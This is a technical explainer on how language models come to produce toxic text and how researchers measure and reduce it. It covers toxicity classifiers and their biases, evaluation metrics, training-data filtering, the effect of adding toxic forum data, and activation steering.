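# Training language models not to produce toxic language, and how this compares with filtering and fine-tuning

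## What toxic language is and where in a model's making it can be reduced

Toxic language is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Common examples are insults, threats and attacks on people for their identity. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can produce such text because it learned to write from web pages, some of which are toxic. Developers can train the model to make toxic text less probable, or leave the model unchanged and check its text before anyone reads it. Comparing the two approaches requires some knowledge of how a model produces its next word and a view on what counts as toxic, which is less settled than the definition above suggests.

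### The definition and the quarrel over it

The definition comes from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind adopted the definition in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) so that readers could compare their results with earlier ones. They cautioned that judgements of toxicity depend on who judges and in what context, and that toxicity is only one of the harms a model can do. For example, the definition doesn't cover a bias that shows up only across thousands of samples, none of them rude.

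Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its definition will last longer because the most widely used open alternative, a classifier named Detoxify, was trained on Jigsaw's data. The definition's faults therefore still matter, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) list several in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The "leave a discussion" clause assumes that toxicity drives people away, which is doubtful because in one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. The public definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions to the people who labelled the training data required only one of the two, so a rude comment that would drive nobody away could be labelled toxic. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which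 targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, but many studies measure one and draw conclusions about the other. Other researchers define toxicity differently. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), for instance, defines it as hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment.

The same words can be toxic in one context and harmless in another. Welbl and colleagues therefore asked raters to judge only the text a model had added to a human-written opening, but to take the opening into account. Their instructions gave the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses". The words "in nice houses" are harmless on their own but make this sentence toxic, while ending it with "in squalor" would make it acceptable. The raters' agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They were unsure about sarcasm, neutral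 reports of war and crime, discriminatory political opinions, and rudeness towards Nazis.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) concludes that no string of text is toxic by itself. Toxicity, in this account, arises when an audience perceives a breach of its norms and feels stress as a result, so an obscene message in Chinese scores low when the reader knows no Chinese. This approach is reasonable for a live forum but much harder to use in training, where a developer has to score millions of sentences with no record of who would read them. The paper accepts that an ordinary classifier can still estimate how far a text would breach norms in some average context, provided its users say which context they assume.

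Classifiers can mistake a reply to a hateful claim for hate, because people who argue against such claims usually repeat them first. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave classifiers pairs of hateful statements and expert-written replies. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies as hateful and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, the best model in that test, flagged 9% and missed 20%. Those systems are old, but newer ones also make mistakes. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of 1.25 million news comments, Yue and Vance (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 called 12% of the harmless comments toxic when they contained no "you", and 51% when they contained four or more. For a single human rater, the rate rose from 6% to 10%. The human labels have a weakness too, because the raters saw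 each comment without the one it answered.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder to label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from the targeted groups to label 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at gay people, Black people and women. Agreement within each group was 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 on the same alpha scale, close to chance. The sample was small and came from professional networks in AI, so it is weak evidence of what any community thinks on average, but it shows that recruiting insiders does not produce one correct label. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran eight current systems on the same posts, and none agreed reliably with the annotators.

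This matters for training because developers use such classifiers to decide which text a model learns from. *SLAyiNG* (2025) is a dataset of queer slang that contains only harmless examples. A hate-speech classifier from the filtering pipeline of Dolma, an open collection of training text, marked 7.81% of them as toxic, and another classifier, HateBERT, marked 31.16%. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model cannot safely use reclaimed terms because it belongs to no community, though they grant that some applications would need an exception. Even a model that should never write these terms may have to understand users who do.

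Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' political and racial attitudes. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). More conservative participants tended to rate harmless posts in African American English as more toxic. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction for the anti-Black posts. An average rating therefore depends on whom the researchers hired, and a model trained on it learns those raters' judgments.

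### How a model comes to write toxic text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The DeepMind model had a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. At each step the model takes the text so far and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum over all tokens j.

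If there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it computes the logits. The aim is to make real text probable. The standard loss for a text x of n tokens is

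L(x) = − Σ log p(x(i) | x(1), …, x(i−1)), with the sum over i = 1, …, n.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the loss without the minus sign and maximise it, which is equivalent. Suppose the third token in the example is an insult and is the token that appears on the web page. The loss at that position is −log 0.09, or 2.41. If the page had contained the first token instead, the loss would have been 0.41. To reduce the loss, training raises the logit of the token on the page in proportion to 1 − p, here 0.91, and lowers the other two in proportion to their own probabilities. The formula has no term for what the token means or whether anyone would want to read it.

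Over many pages, the model learns to copy the frequencies in its data. If web writers follow a certain opening with an insult 4 times in 100, a model that gives the insult a probability of 0.04 has an average loss of 0.168 at that point, while a model that gives it 0.001 has an average loss of 0.277. Standard pretraining therefore penalizes a model for being less toxic than its data.

Measurements fit this account. Welbl and colleagues trained their model on C4, a cleaned collection of web text in which 0.6% of documents score as toxic, compared with 4.3% in the training data for GPT-2, an older model. When the models generated 25 texts without a prompt, at least one was toxic 16% of the time for their model and 33% of the time for GPT-2. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ in more than their data. The better evidence is that retraining the same design on roughly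 the least toxic fifth of C4 lowered the rate from 16% to 4%.

Two more quantities recur in this research, both computed from the same probabilities. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text that it did not train on, and it equals the exponential of the average loss per token. The DeepMind model's loss of 2.40 gives a perplexity of about 11, as if the model were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, but the values are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. If the test text contains insults, a model that has learned to assign them lower probability will predict that text worse, so some rise in perplexity after successful training is intended.

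Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log (P(k) / Q(k)).

If training cuts the probability of an insult from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises that of everything else from 0.90 to 0.99, the KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.07. The divergence of the old model from the new is 0.14, so the direction has to be stated. Developers use KL divergence as a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training against toxic language does not damage the model's ability to write. Korbak and colleagues instead used it to measure general ability, estimating from 4,096 samples how far each of their small models was from GPT-3, a much larger one. They acknowledge that this measure favours models with the same standard training as GPT-3.

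### Where developers can act

There are six points at which a developer can intervene, in the order in which they occur.

1. In data selection, developers decide which toxic passages to remove, rewrite or keep before training begins.
2. In the pretraining loss, they add a penalty for toxic tokens or attach labels to passages, so that the model learns from toxic text without learning to imitate it by default.
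3. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually with the standard loss.
4. In preference or reward training, they replace the text to copy with comparisons between replies, or with a score for what the model itself wrote.
5. In steering during generation, a second program shifts the model's logits or internal activations away from toxic continuations while the text is still growing.
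6. With an output filter, a separate check blocks or replaces the text after the model has produced it.

"Filtering" can refer to two different methods. Training-data filtering removes toxic documents or passages before the model trains on them, while output filtering acts on what the finished model writes. Welbl and colleagues tested both, calling them "train-filter" and "test-filter". For train-filter, they dropped every C4 document above a chosen Perspective score and trained a new model on the rest, which was 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents depending on the cut-off. For test-filter, they left the model unchanged and had it generate up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, they returned the one with the lowest score.

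Despite its name, training-data filtering is a training method. Korbak and colleagues make this explicit by writing it as the standard loss, but set to zero for any document whose average score fails to meet a threshold. When people ask whether to train a model or filter it, they normally mean filtering its output.

Many current output filters are language models, so the mathematics above applies to them too. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes a text and a written policy and computes logits for "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the text breaks the policy. Logits of 1 and 0 would give "Yes" a probability of 0.73. In their tests, Chance and Chang counted a text as a violation if the probability of "Yes" was above 0.5.

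The choice of classifier matters when filtering either training data or a model's output. Welbl and colleagues graded their results with Perspective, so they used a different classifier to filter output. They did use Perspective to filter the training data, because it was the closest match to the grader. Hartmann and colleagues object in general to filtering and grading with the same classifier. If a classifier wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, filtering with it removes the dialect from the training data, and grading with it then counts the loss as an improvement.

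Data selection, a modified pretraining loss, fine-tuning and reward training all affect the weights a model ends up with, while steering and output filters leave the weights unchanged. Suppose a model insults its reader in 10% of replies. Training might reduce that to 1%, and so might an output filter that catches nine in ten insults and replaces them with a polite refusal. But the model behind the filter still writes insults in 10% of replies, and anyone who runs a copy of the weights without the filter will see all of them. Copies of the trained model keep the lower rate, along with the effects of any mistakes in the training labels. Correcting those mistakes means training again, whereas the operator of a filter can change its threshold or replace the classifier without touching the model.

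## Measuring toxicity before and after training

Researchers test whether training has made a model less toxic by having it continue the same openings before and after, scoring every continuation for toxicity with a classifier, and comparing the scores. Most follow a procedure from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The procedure takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but its results depend heavily on how many continuations the researchers sample and which classifier they use.

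### The standard procedure

A prompt is an opening that a model has to continue. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, averaging about 12 tokens, became the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts scored as toxic and 77,000 did not. Researchers usually report results for the two groups separately, because models tend to continue in the prompt's tone. *GLaM* (2021), for example, reports that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

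Other prompt sets test how a model writes about particular groups. For *BOLD*, Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021) collected neutral beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". *ToxiGen* (2022) contains 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. Half are harmless, and the rest are mostly implicitly toxic, meaning that they demean people without swear words or slurs. *ToxiGen* is mainly for training and testing classifiers, but developers also use its statements as prompts.

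The model then generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. It picks each token at random from the most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, so the continuations differ. A classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation without its prompt. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the EMT is 0.6 and the TP is two thirds.

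GPT-2 had an EMT of 0.75 and a TP of 0.88 on toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. This means it produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the non-toxic prompts. EMT never falls to zero, even for a harmless model, because the highest of 25 low scores is still above zero. Without a prompt, the most heavily treated model that Welbl and colleagues tested had a TP of 0.00 but an EMT of 0.11.

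A model that wrote only gibberish could do well on both measures, so researchers also measure perplexity and run at least one test of ability. They often use LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a story passage from its wider context. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) find the training tokens that do most to promote toxicity and penalise the model for predicting them. They removed every text with a toxicity score of 0.25 or more from both tests, so that a model would not score worse for having become worse at predicting insults. The method still reduced the ability of a model with a billion weights, raising perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2 and lowering LAMBADA accuracy from 50.9% to 46.4%.

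### How sampling changes the result

Suppose that 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, whatever the prompt. The chance that all 25 continuations of a prompt are harmless is 0.98^25, or 60%, so the TP is 40%. If training reduces the rate to 0.2%, the TP falls to 5%. With other numbers of continuations, the same two models would get very different results:

| Continuations per prompt | TP if 2% are toxic | TP if 0.2% are toxic |
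|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 25 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% |

Training makes toxic text ten times rarer in every row, but TP falls about eightfold with 25 continuations and hardly at all with 1,000. EMT also grows with the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2's EMT was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100, and for most of the five models that Gehman and colleagues tested, it exceeded 0.9 over 1,000. A service that answers millions of people samples far more than that, so a low TP over 25 texts is weak evidence of how toxic the worst text its users see will be.

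TP also cannot be converted into a rate per reply, because real models are more toxic on some prompts than others. If 4% of prompts drew toxic text half the time and the rest never did, the average rate would again be 2%, but the TP would be 4% instead of 40%. A third measure, the toxic fraction, avoids this problem because it is the share of all continuations that score as toxic. It is the main toxicity measure in HELM, a public comparison of language models. HELM's EMT and TP are not comparable with those from the standard procedure because HELM samples only five continuations per prompt, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023).

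The length of the continuations also affects measured toxicity. Cutting them off after exactly 20 tokens can shorten a longer word to "ass", which a classifier then flags. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the TP of their standard model on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37, while that of the model trained on the most strictly filtered data fell from 0.17 to 0.04. Filtering therefore reduced TP by a factor of 2.6 in the first set-up and about 9 in the second. Length can also change comparisons between groups. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), GPT-2's continuations of *BOLD* openings about women were 1.07 times as toxic as those about men after 10 tokens, and 1.4 times as toxic after 50.

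### What the classifiers learned, and what they miss

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Text from a language model is outside that range, and the classifier is less reliable on it. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its researchers agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, which is enough to cover a 20-token continuation but not a whole web page.

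Detoxify, which was trained on Jigsaw's data, scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation. It is also poor at distinguishing degrees of toxicity. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) includes three quite different continuations that all score between 0.995 and 0.998, although one merely describes a woman shouting profanities. Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) computed with Detoxify therefore measures how often a model produces toxic text better than how severe that text is.

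ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a classifier fine-tuned on the *ToxiGen* statements, is better suited to detecting implicit toxicity, which was rare in Detoxify's training data. Its training text is about minority groups, so it included fewer examples of insults to individuals. All of these tools can also overrate the toxicity of text that merely names a minority or uses its dialect. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text.

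### Where human raters disagree with the scores

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with ratings from 49 people. They chose 300 texts from each version of their model, including extra high-scoring ones because a detoxified model produces few, and weighted the results to correct for this. At least three people rated each text. On average, versions with lower Perspective scores also got lower human toxicity ratings, so the training had made the model less toxic by human standards too.

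Human and automatic scores agreed much less on individual texts, and their agreement mostly fell as the detoxification became stronger. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the texts in the same order, was 0.49 for the standard model, 0.30 after the strictest filtering of the training data, and 0.17 when an output filter was added. Steering the model as well raised it back to 0.49, but that sample contained only three texts from the highest quarter of the scale, so this is weak evidence of a recovery.

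Most texts from the strongly detoxified versions that scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Perspective gave 0.90 to a description of a beer and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass lessons, plausibly because they contain the words "spiciness" and "spiccato", which begin with the letters of an ethnic slur. The share of flagged texts containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% in the standard model to 30.2% after the strictest data filtering.

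The rarity of toxic text may explain why there are so many false alarms. Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. In such a collection, nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 would be toxic. If only one text in ten is toxic overall, a text with the same score has a 50% chance of being toxic, and if one in a hundred is, the chance is 8%. Successful training makes toxic text rarer, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of toxicity.

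EMT and TP make this worse because they depend on the highest of 25 scores, which is the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless text in 500. A model that never wrote anything toxic would then have a TP of 5%, the same as the trained model in the worked example. Reductions below 5% may only mean that the model has learned to avoid words the classifier tends to flag.

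Human ratings are the obvious check, but they are expensive, and the work can be hard on raters. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their raters, 62% said the work affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. That is a good reason to have people rate only a few hundred well-chosen texts and score the rest with software.

### When one classifier does every job

When researchers use the same classifier to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model, the grades hide the classifier's mistakes. The same happens when they grade a model with the classifier that rewarded it during training. Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity throughout the field, with researchers using Perspective to label data, training models on the labels, and then scoring those models with Perspective.

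The experiments by Coalson and colleagues show how much the choice of grader can matter. They used Detoxify both to pick the examples from which their method learned what toxicity is and to score the finished models. For one model, Pythia-1B, they also report scores from ToxiGen-RoBERTa. The table compares their method with a model trained on data filtered by Detoxify, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

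| Treatment of Pythia-1B | EMT by Detoxify | EMT by ToxiGen-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.548 |
| Data filtered with Detoxify | 0.375 | 0.404 |
| DPO | 0.437 | 0.401 |
| IF-GUIDE | 0.118 | 0.245 |

Filtering clearly beats DPO when Detoxify is the grader. With ToxiGen-RoBERTa, that advantage disappears, and the improvement from IF-GUIDE shrinks from fivefold to a little over twofold. Part of the difference must come from what each grader measures, since Coalson and colleagues added ToxiGen-RoBERTa to measure implicit toxicity, not to test for circularity. IF-GUIDE still has the lowest score with both graders, which is stronger evidence for it than either result alone.

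The usual remedy for this circularity is to score the output with a classifier that wasn't used in training, and to have people rate a sample. Results from Welbl and colleagues give some support to using a separate classifier. Perspective's correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.49 to 0.30 after they used it to filter the training data, while a separate classifier's dropped only from 0.59 to 0.54. But when they used the separate classifier to filter output, its correlation was still 0.62 and Perspective's fell to 0.35, the opposite of what circularity would lead us to expect. Each correlation is based on 300 texts. A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, and Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective because both were trained on Jigsaw's labels.

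### The closure of Perspective API

Much of this research uses Perspective to score toxicity, but the tool closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, first posted in April 2026, Hartmann and colleagues count 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that evaluate language models with it and 29 that filter training data with it.

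The Perspective API's scores were unstable well before its closure. Jigsaw occasionally retrained the model without version numbers, and often without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*, whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. When they rescored the texts behind the HELM comparison, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity (EMT) of a detoxification method that had appeared only months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%.

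Newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so a researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied the older methods' results from a 2021 paper would have made the new method look better than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the generated texts with the date of scoring, and to rescore all the texts before comparing results. Researchers will not be able to rescore texts with Perspective after December.

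Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. These are only for comparison with past work, because the archive can't be used to score a new model's output. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions whose scores have been checked against real rates of toxicity. They also want a lasting replacement that has a stated definition of what it measures, takes context into account, reports how much people disagree, and does not depend on one company's money. They conclude that no existing classifier meets these requirements, and they do not test or price a system that would. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, has the same weakness as Perspective, because the company can change the model at any time.

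### What researchers use in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a successor to Perspective. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (January 2026) still uses it, with a cut-off of 50%. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (May 2026) instead uses two guard models, Llama-Guard-3-8B and PolyGuard-Qwen, which are language models trained to classify replies as safe or unsafe. They take the prompt as input along with the reply, which suits chat models because a reply like "Yes, all of them" can be harmless or hateful depending on the question. The prompts used to test chat models are also changing, from half-sentences to questions. Coalson and colleagues, for instance, also tested on AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke unsafe answers.

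However, guard models measure more than toxicity. The 14 categories in *Where Does Toxicity Live?* include self-harm and privacy violations as well as hate, so the share of unsafe replies may fall even if the model produces almost as many insults as before. Studies of toxic language need separate results for each category.

Researchers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge. The judge's instructions in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) define toxic content and set a scale from 1 to 5, on which even "slight informality" can score a 2. Researchers can adapt such instructions to their own definition, but the choice of model matters at least as much. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared several judges on posts by fans of otome games, a genre of romance game. DeepSeek-V3 caught 80% of the toxic posts, and 84% of the posts it flagged were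 toxic. The figures for Perspective were 58% and 37%. A smaller DeepSeek model did worse than Perspective, at 40% and 9%, and OpenAI's moderation service caught only 12% of the toxic posts. The service's overall accuracy was still 89%, because most posts were harmless and it rarely flagged anything.

A judge model's scale also needs a cut-off, and a rating of 50 out of 100 does not mean the same thing for every model. Yue and Vance asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and flagged the highest-rated comments until they had flagged as many as the human raters had. This keeps an oversensitive judge from inflating the total, but the judge can still flag the wrong comments, and the method requires human labels for the same text.

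## Removing, rewriting or keeping toxic text in the pretraining data

A model learns to write insults from its training text, so developers can remove the insults before training. Google did this in 2019 for its T5 model, and many developers have since done the same. Filtering makes models less toxic, but it also makes them worse at recognising toxic text. Some recent experiments suggest that a model can end up less toxic if its training data includes some toxic text and its developers take steps to reduce its toxicity after training. Developers can also rewrite the toxic text and train on the new version.

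### How a filter decides what to remove

The fastest filter is a word list. The original version of C4 left out every web page that contained any word from a public list of obscenities and slurs. Welbl and colleagues point out that this also removes pages that use a listed word harmlessly. A toxicity classifier can take the surrounding text into account, but the developer has to choose a score above which to drop a document. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), the documentation for the Perspective classifier recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose.

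Because training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, some developers use a word list to rule out most of them before running a classifier on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for a different subject, biology that could help someone make a weapon. About 92% of documents contained too few listed terms to need further checking. A classifier checked the other 8%, which took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, were more concerned about missing harmful text. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms.

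Most of these filters remove whole documents, so one abusive comment can get a news article discarded, while a longer article with the same comment may pass because the comment is a smaller part of it. Highly toxic documents also tend to be long, about 2.5 times the average length in C4, so the filter removes a larger share of the text than of the documents. Some of the removed text is well written. When Longpre and colleagues scored the Pile, a collection from 22 sources, books were the most toxic source but also among the highest in quality.

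The same threshold can remove very different amounts of text from different collections. Welbl and colleagues filtered a version of C4 with a Perspective threshold of 0.2 and kept 85% of the documents. Longpre and colleagues used a version without the word-list filter, where a much more lenient threshold of 0.7 kept 86% and a threshold of 0.3 kept only 61%. The word list had presumably removed many of the worst pages from the version Welbl and colleagues used, though this may not explain the whole gap. Developers should check how much of their own data a threshold would remove before copying it from another project.

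### What filtering does to the model

Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on each filtered version of C4. The table shows each model's toxicity probability (TP) and its loss on harmless documents (toxicity scores below 0.1) and toxic ones (0.5 or more).

| Threshold | Documents kept | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts | Loss, harmless text | Loss, toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
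| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The mildest of the three filters offered the best trade-off. It removed the most toxic 15% of documents, which achieved more than half of the total reduction in TP and barely changed the loss on harmless text. The strictest filter removed another 63% of the documents for a smaller additional reduction in TP, and it harmed the model much more. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and overall loss was about as high as that of a model less than a third the size trained on unfiltered data.

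An output filter on the unfiltered model did better than any of them, with a TP of 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones, and required no new pretraining. Adding it to the model trained with the strictest data filter lowered these to 0.08 and 0.01. If the only aim is a low score for text that users see, filtering the training data is therefore an inefficient way to achieve it. The case for filtering the data has to rest on how the model behaves when nobody runs an output filter.

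The higher loss on toxic text is partly intended, but a model that has seen little toxic text may also be worse at recognising it, which is a problem if the model is used for moderation. Welbl and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind when they trained a small toxicity detector on each model's internal activations. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 after the strictest filtering.

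Longpre and colleagues examined the same trade-off in models with 1.5 billion weights. Removing more toxic text from the training data made the models write less of it but also made them worse at identifying it, even though every model was trained further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before the test. The models that identified toxicity best on every dataset were trained on data from an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents. Longpre and colleagues recommend this filter for models meant to detect toxicity.

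Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were also worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity. Averaged over a range of subjects, performance fell by 1.2% with a threshold of 0.7 and by 2.7% with a threshold of 0.3. Having less text to learn from may explain some of this drop, as they caution, but not all of it, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the data and improved the answers by 1.7%. Removing the 9% of documents that a separate classifier rated lowest in quality improved the answers by 2.5%, but it also made the models more toxic, so a developer who applies both kinds of filter will probably lose some of the reduction in toxicity.

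These results date from 2021 and 2023 and concern base models, which have only been pretrained. Most people now use models that have had further training, so how toxic a model is after that training matters more than how toxic it was before.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured toxicity before and after such treatment. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of C4, which they treated as clean. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the data. Every version had the same amount of clean text, which rules out the problem in the earlier filtering studies. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice from different random starting points.

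The 4chan posts did little harm to the models' general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%. Guessing gives 25%, so these differences are too small to mean much. The models' ability to detect toxic statements improved steadily as the share of 4chan text grew.

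#### The entanglement argument

Why might toxic training text make a model easier to detoxify? The argument concerns how a model stores concepts. While it processes a text, a model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A model knows many more concepts than the space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Pushing the activations away from one concept then disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

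E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another one or points exactly the opposite way.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions. The best possible arrangement has an average entanglement of 0.43, and the trained models averaged about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were even more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply as more examples of them were added. If toxicity is similarly rare in a filtered collection, the model may store it in nearly the same direction as some unrelated, more common concept. Suppressing toxicity would then damage that concept too.

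Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Olmo-1B. They used a separate probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, to classify *ToxiGen* statements as toxic or not. With 25% 4chan text, average probe accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more of the heads reached high accuracy.

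This support is weaker than it may appear, because a probe measures how easily one can read toxicity from the activations, not how much toxicity's direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Li and colleagues measured entanglement itself only in the model with 4 dimensions. The high-accuracy heads still matter in practice because the next step of the experiment relies on them.

#### Toxicity before and after steering

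That step was inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering. As the model generates text, the method takes the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their activations toward lower toxicity. The user sets the size of the shift. Li and colleagues tried three strengths on 3,000 prompts from each of *ToxiGen* and *RealToxicityPrompts*, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. The table's last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

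| Training data | Steering | *ToxiGen* | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

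Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every strength. Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased from 0 to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. The paper is known for this smile-shaped curve. Li and colleagues say that the best share will differ for other models and that they would not recommend 25% to anyone.

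The same steering strength reduces the two models' abilities by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss of ability. On *RealToxicityPrompts*, medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one give almost equal scores, 14.3 and 13.3. The 4chan model keeps a large advantage on *ToxiGen*, at 8.2 against 19.8, but the probes were trained on *ToxiGen* statements, which may have helped. The 4chan model's lowest scores came with strong steering, which raised its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

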